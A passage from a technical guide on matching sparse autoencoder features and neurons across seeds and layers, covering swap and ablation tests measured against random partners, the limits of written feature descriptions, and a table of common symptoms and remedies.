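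Splitting probably doesn't explain why most unmatched features lack a partner in an SAE trained from another seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations* tried to reproduce each feature's effect with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. In the best of three settings, this raised successes from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560, and it rarely worked for features whose single match was poor. This fits the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found, because two groups of features can span the same directions and still fire on different tokens.

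### Swap the units and measure the effect

A match can have a high score and still fail in use. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares SAEs for separately trained transformers. For Pythia models, it reports an average best decoder cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, but it also reports that the encoder fails badly when one model's SAE is used on the other's activations. The failure should be less extreme between adjacent layers because they share a residual stream, but decoder cosines alone would not reveal it.

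The most direct test replaces a unit with its partner, runs the rest of the model and measures the prediction loss. For SAE features, the partner's contribution takes the place of the original one in the reconstruction. For neurons, one inserts the partner's weights after correcting their sign and scale. The loss needs a comparison, because replacing one unit among thousands changes little even if the partner is wrong. A useful measure is

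(loss with a random partner − loss with the match) / (loss with a random partner − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.70, and it rises to 2.80 with a random partner but only to 2.72 with the match. The match then avoids 80% of the increase. It is also better to measure the loss on tokens where the unit fires, because a feature that is active on one token in 330 and changes the loss there by 0.33 changes the overall average by only 0.001.

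Cao and colleagues' replacement test shows why a comparison with random partners matters. In Gemma-2-2B, the loss was nearly the same for every method. In GPT-2, the method with the fewest similar pairs (8.6%) had a loss of 3.785, compared with 3.774 for the best method. Without the loss for random partners, one cannot tell whether a difference of 0.011 is large.

A second test removes each unit separately and compares the effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations* does this for SAEs with different seeds on the same layer. Let δ be the change in the model's output when one removes a feature, and δ′ the change when one removes its match instead. The error is

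Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over images, and a pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a match with exactly half the effect of the original just passes. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed in the three settings. When the matches were permuted among the features, none of 4,608 pairs did. But even of the 512 pairs in one setting with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, 208 failed.

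Running the later layers for every feature is slow, so the paper also compares what the two features add at the layer itself. The same error then becomes

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever r is, this can't fall below 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is too low, even if both features fire identically. A pair with both cosines at 0.9 also fails, because their product is 0.81. A decoder cosine cutoff of 0.7 may be enough to find related features, but not interchangeable ones.

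This shortcut disagreed with the full test on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs per setting. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and the two tests still disagreed about it on new images. The later layers evidently responded to a difference that was small where the features were active.

The full test is harder to interpret for adjacent layers. Removing a feature in layer 10 also changes what layer 11 computes, while removing its match after layer 11 doesn't. Features that the stream only carries forward may also pass the test, so it is better to remove features of the MLP outputs when looking for blocks that do similar work. Pairwise tests can also miss joint effects, and detecting those requires ablations like those Droste and colleagues used for triples.

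### Read the descriptions last

Written descriptions help find interesting pairs but are weak evidence that a match is real. Paulo and Belrose found that many features without a partner had good descriptions. One feature responded to abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations, and a language model using this description to predict where the feature fired scored 0.85. Its match in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.44, was described as "Punctuation marks", and that description scored 0.49.

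Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features reappeared across seeds, but descriptions of the features could still score highly. A high-scoring description therefore doesn't show that the model learned the feature.

Descriptions can also be too general to tell two features apart. For example, many features respond to arithmetic, and "addition" would describe all of them. Cao and colleagues instead gave Gemma-2-2B all 100 sums of two single digits and recorded each feature's activation on the equals sign. These activations form a 10 by 10 grid, in which a feature that fires only when the first number is 5 appears as a single row. Volunteers then compared the grids of matched features without knowing which method had matched them. This test only works for concepts that one can vary systematically, but it reveals differences that a short description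 would leave out.

If descriptions are the only way to check matches, the judge should also rate random pairs from the same layers. Finding similar descriptions in 40% of matched pairs is strong evidence of real matches if the rate for random pairs is 2%, but not if it is 30%, which could easily happen in layers with many features for punctuation or parts of words.

### Common symptoms and remedies

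| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many units choose the same partner | A direction common to the whole layer, duplicate features, a very short vector under squared distance, or several features that really merge | Subtract the layer's average vector, group duplicates and use cosines. If the pattern remains, match groups instead of pairs |
| Scores are close to those of the shuffled control | Too little text, or no correspondence | Use more text, and leave units unmatched if the scores don't improve |
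| Partners change between halves of the text | Rarely active units or nearly tied candidates | Use more text and require a clear lead over the second-best candidate |
| Matches disappear with another SAE seed | The SAE divides the same subspace differently each time | Trace only features that recur, or compare subspaces |
| A feature has several moderate matches | Splitting or combining, either by the model or by the SAE | Repeat the match with another dictionary size |
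| Matching fails in early layers | SAEs with different L0, low agreement between seeds, or features with several meanings | Choose SAEs with similar L0, measure agreement between seeds in the same layer, and compare active tokens instead of descriptions |
| Correlations are strongly negative | Sign flips in gated neurons, or neurons with truly opposite effects | Multiply the correlation by the cosine of the down vectors |
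| Scores are good but swapping the units does not preserve their effect | Similar decoders with different encoders, or activations of different strength | Compare what both units add on each token, and require a higher cosine |
| Good and random partners give the same loss | The unit rarely fires, or other units compensate for it | Measure only active tokens, and replace many units at once |
| A merged model works well although its pairs are poor | Fine-tuning repaired the damage | Measure the loss before fine-tuning and compare it with an unmatched merge |
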